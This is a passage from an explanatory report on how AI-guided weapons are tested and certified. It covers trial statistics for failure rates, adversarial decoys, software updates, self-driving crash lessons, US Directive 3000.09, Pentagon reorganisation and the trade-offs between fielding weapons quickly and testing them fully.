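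Designers could reduce the flicker by showing the warning only after confidence has stayed low for half a second. But in the earlier example, the operator stopped the drone with one second to spare, so this delay would use up half the margin.

The abort command goes from the operator to the drone, and it can fail when the designer and the operator intend different things by it. The designer may have meant "crash in the nearest empty field", while operators come to use the button to mean "circle and look again". An operator who presses it for a second look then crashes an armed drone into a field that may not be empty.

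Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented airport, where AI software recommends a new landing order after an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. In their analysis, a controller who cannot understand the recommendation may start ignoring the software or follow it blindly. The cause may be unusual data or a recommendation that keeps changing. The case was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. Because the software is fictional, the example shows how to carry out the analysis but not whether it finds faults that other engineers would miss. Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for the tracing step, and present the method as an addition to established safety engineering.

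Earlier military work has the same limit. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, analysed AI aids for air and missile defence in scenarios that the team devised. In one scenario, poor training data could make a ship miss an incoming attack or fire on something harmless. To measure how well such analyses predict failures, researchers could give several teams the same unfinished design and later compare the failures each team listed with those that occurred in service.

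### How many clean trials prove a low failure rate

Neither analysis produces a failure rate, which has to come from trials. If a weapon fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

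(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this works out at p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To support a claim that a weapon fails no more than once in 10,000 trials, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 50 flights a day, a test range would take 600 days to complete them. If the weapon failed once, the testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

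Published tests of AI-guided drones are small. In the Ukrainian government's comparison, each company had three attempts, so even a drone that hit its target all three times could miss more than half of its targets in the long run.

The Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties in 2003. If the risk had been the same on every flight, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 5% chance of producing at least one shootdown. To show that the rate was below 1 in 20,000, the Army would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a shootdown.

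Testers can find a fault with far fewer trials if they choose the conditions. The Tornado's IFF transponder was dead, and the aircraft was descending towards a battery. Random flights would seldom combine the two, but a tester who suspected a problem could have set them up in an afternoon. Such a trial can prove that a fault exists, but it doesn't show how often the fault would matter in war.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the 30,000 flights take place at 50 sites, with 600 flights at each, and the recogniser either works every time at a site or fails every time. The flights then amount to only 50 trials, and even if none failed, the drone could still fail at up to 6% of all sites. Swarms present the same problem, because 30 drones that share a model and attack together may amount to little more than one trial.

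### Adapting enemies and changing software

A clean test record applies only to the conditions tested, and an enemy has every reason to change them. Suppose a drone's true failure rate on the test range is one in 10,000 attacks. If the enemy finds a decoy that fools the drone 20% of the time and uses it in 10% of attacks, the drone will fail in at least 2% of attacks, 200 times the tested rate. More trials without the decoy would not have predicted this. Testers can hire a team to play the enemy, but that team has less time and motivation than a real opponent.

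Software updates also weaken the claim, because the earlier trials tested a recogniser that is no longer in use. An army that releases a new version every month and flies each one 1,000 times can never support a claim that the current version's failure rate is below about 0.3%. It could pool the results of all versions only by assuming that they fail equally often, which is what it needs to check.

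After an update, engineers can recover part of the old evidence by running the new version on thousands of stored images from past flights in an hour. This catches an update that breaks something the old version could do. It cannot show how the new version will handle a decoy that isn't in the stored images, or whether the drone will still turn away in time when told to abort.

### Crashes that developers did not foresee

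Companies have to report self-driving car crashes to the US road-safety regulator, so there is a large public record of learned software failing outside the test track. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, draws lessons for weapons from crashes in California in 2023.

| Type of crash | Share | Did developers anticipate it? |
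|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that isn't there and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by somebody else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake: the car sees correctly but acts wrongly | 7% | Yes |

By this count, 83% of the crashes were of types that emerged only after the cars were on public roads.

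The largest category, the 50% of crashes that were rear-end strikes possibly caused by false detections, is also the least certain. Cummings reports that rear-end strikes make up about 30% of crashes with human drivers, so some of the 50% would probably have happened anyway. At the human ratio of 30 rear-end strikes to 70 other crashes, the other 50 crashes in every 100 would come with about 21 ordinary rear-end strikes, leaving 29 to blame on false detections. Unforeseen types would then still make up more than half of all crashes. These shares do not show how often the cars crashed per mile.

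The best-known case happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. It had no sensors to detect a person underneath it. The car could have passed an emergency braking test that did not show what it would do after a collision.

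On roads, as on battlefields, learned software interprets camera images of a cluttered scene, rare events cause much of the harm, and a person often has too little time to step in. But other road users are not trying to fool a self-driving car. Companies can also drive the same streets every day and keep the data from each crash, whereas a drone usually destroys itself and its records. When its software is uncertain, a car can usually slow down safely, but a missile cannot stop in the air.

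The consequences of an error also differ, since a false detection makes a car brake but could make a weapon attack. All of these differences make failures harder to find or more harmful in war. A weapon used far out at sea might be an exception, because the scene there is much simpler than a city street. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence about weapons. The finding more likely to apply to weapons is that experienced developers, after years of testing, failed to anticipate the most common ways their product would crash.

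Cummings concludes that developers cannot find such failures by simulation alone, and urges governments to pay for physical test ranges. A range would also have limits, since the cars' main problems appeared on public streets.

### What American rules require

US Directive 3000.09 requires developers to test that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. If its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again. Senior officials review autonomous weapons covered by the directive before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, and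 a law passed for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

These rules address the enemy and the updates, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. One programme could comply after 50 flights and another after 50,000.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), which put the deadline in early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Public accounts do not show whether the Pentagon met it. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation".

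The Pentagon has already shrunk its independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Cummings writes that the US government has significantly reduced its workforce for testing AI. The workload is unlikely to fall to match, because the Pentagon plans many more autonomous weapons.

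In September 2026, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to set up a new command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project includes a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Testers inside such a command would be close to the users, and that kind of closeness helped programmers fix the Kabul airlift software within hours. But the testers would also be judging weapons that their own organisation wanted to field.

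Separate Pentagon software rules, which took effect on 8 September, require a person to review and approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reviewers can read such code line by line, but they could not check a retrained recogniser this way.

### Certification before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A company would have to show that its AI system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also supply a "model card" listing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and the uses for which it was not certified.

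The group's example is Maven, the American targeting system. Developers had trained its image recognition largely on data from the Middle East, and it was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until they added local satellite images. A model card could have shown this limitation before anyone relied on the system there, but not the unforeseen kinds of failure that were most common in the car crashes.

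In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems. They proposed that officials turn these into testable contract terms and that commanders use them as a checklist before a mission. One group of questions covers whether the tests represented the expected battlefield as fully as was feasible.

Certification is hard to time. Before winning a contract, a company may have only a prototype and little money for trials, so a strict standard would favour large firms and a loose one would prove little. A certificate also covers only one version of the software. Congress could ease both problems by requiring a modest certificate for the first contract and a stricter one before deployment, with new tests after each major update.

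Americans for Responsible Innovation also want a person to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. The proposal relies partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers grasp a traffic scene. According to the group, people need about three seconds for minimal awareness and gain little more after seven.

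A five-second pause would not have helped in several of the accidents described earlier. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, as did the captain of *Gettysburg*, and Captain Rogers had several minutes, so they lacked correct information more than time. A mandatory pause might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, when an order to ready the launchers released a missile at once, but the exemption for urgent defence could well have covered the Patriot.

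### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill, as it did at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived a day late. Hegseth argued for speed in general when he announced the new command, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Suppose a new interceptor would save 10 lives a month, and thorough testing would take another year. Waiting for the tests would then mean 120 more deaths. If the untested interceptor had a 5% chance of shooting down an airliner with 200 people aboard during that year, fielding it early would cause 10 deaths on average. The army should field it, and waiting would be better only if the chance were above 60%.

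The calculation depends on figures that nobody knows before testing, and the estimate of lives saved often comes from people who want to sell or field the weapon. The calculation also counts all deaths equally, even though the interceptor protects soldiers and endangers airline passengers. The army often has a third choice, such as using the interceptor only where no airliners fly.

Supporters of rapid fielding also argue that real use reveals faults sooner. In an October letter, the leaders of Project Agincourt wrote that performance in combat, exercises and competitions would decide which systems the Pentagon expanded. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the letter, in which they promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

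Fielding a weapon in small batches limits the harm done before an army discovers a fault. Suppose a drone has a fault that causes one wrong attack in 200, and each drone attacks once. A first batch of 100 drones would have a 39% chance of revealing the fault, and would make 0.5 wrong attacks on average. A batch of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal it, but would make about five wrong attacks. If the army fielded 10,000 at once and looked at the results only afterwards, it could expect 50 wrong attacks.

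But the army learns only from failures that somebody notices. If observers recognise half of the wrong attacks, the chance that the first 100 drones reveal the fault falls to 22%. For drones with no link, the chance may be much lower. Small batches are also poor at revealing faults that affect a whole swarm at once. If one mission in 20 fails completely, there is a 60% chance that none of the first ten will.

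An army can collect evidence with less risk by letting the software recommend targets while people continue to choose them. The software records what it would have attacked, and analysts later compare its choices with the operators' and examine every disagreement. Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months this year. At that rate, a force could gather 30,000 comparisons in about nine months. It would need a video link to each drone. It would also need a reliable way to establish what each target was, because the comparison cannot reveal an error that the operator and the software both make, such as mistaking a tractor for a howitzer.
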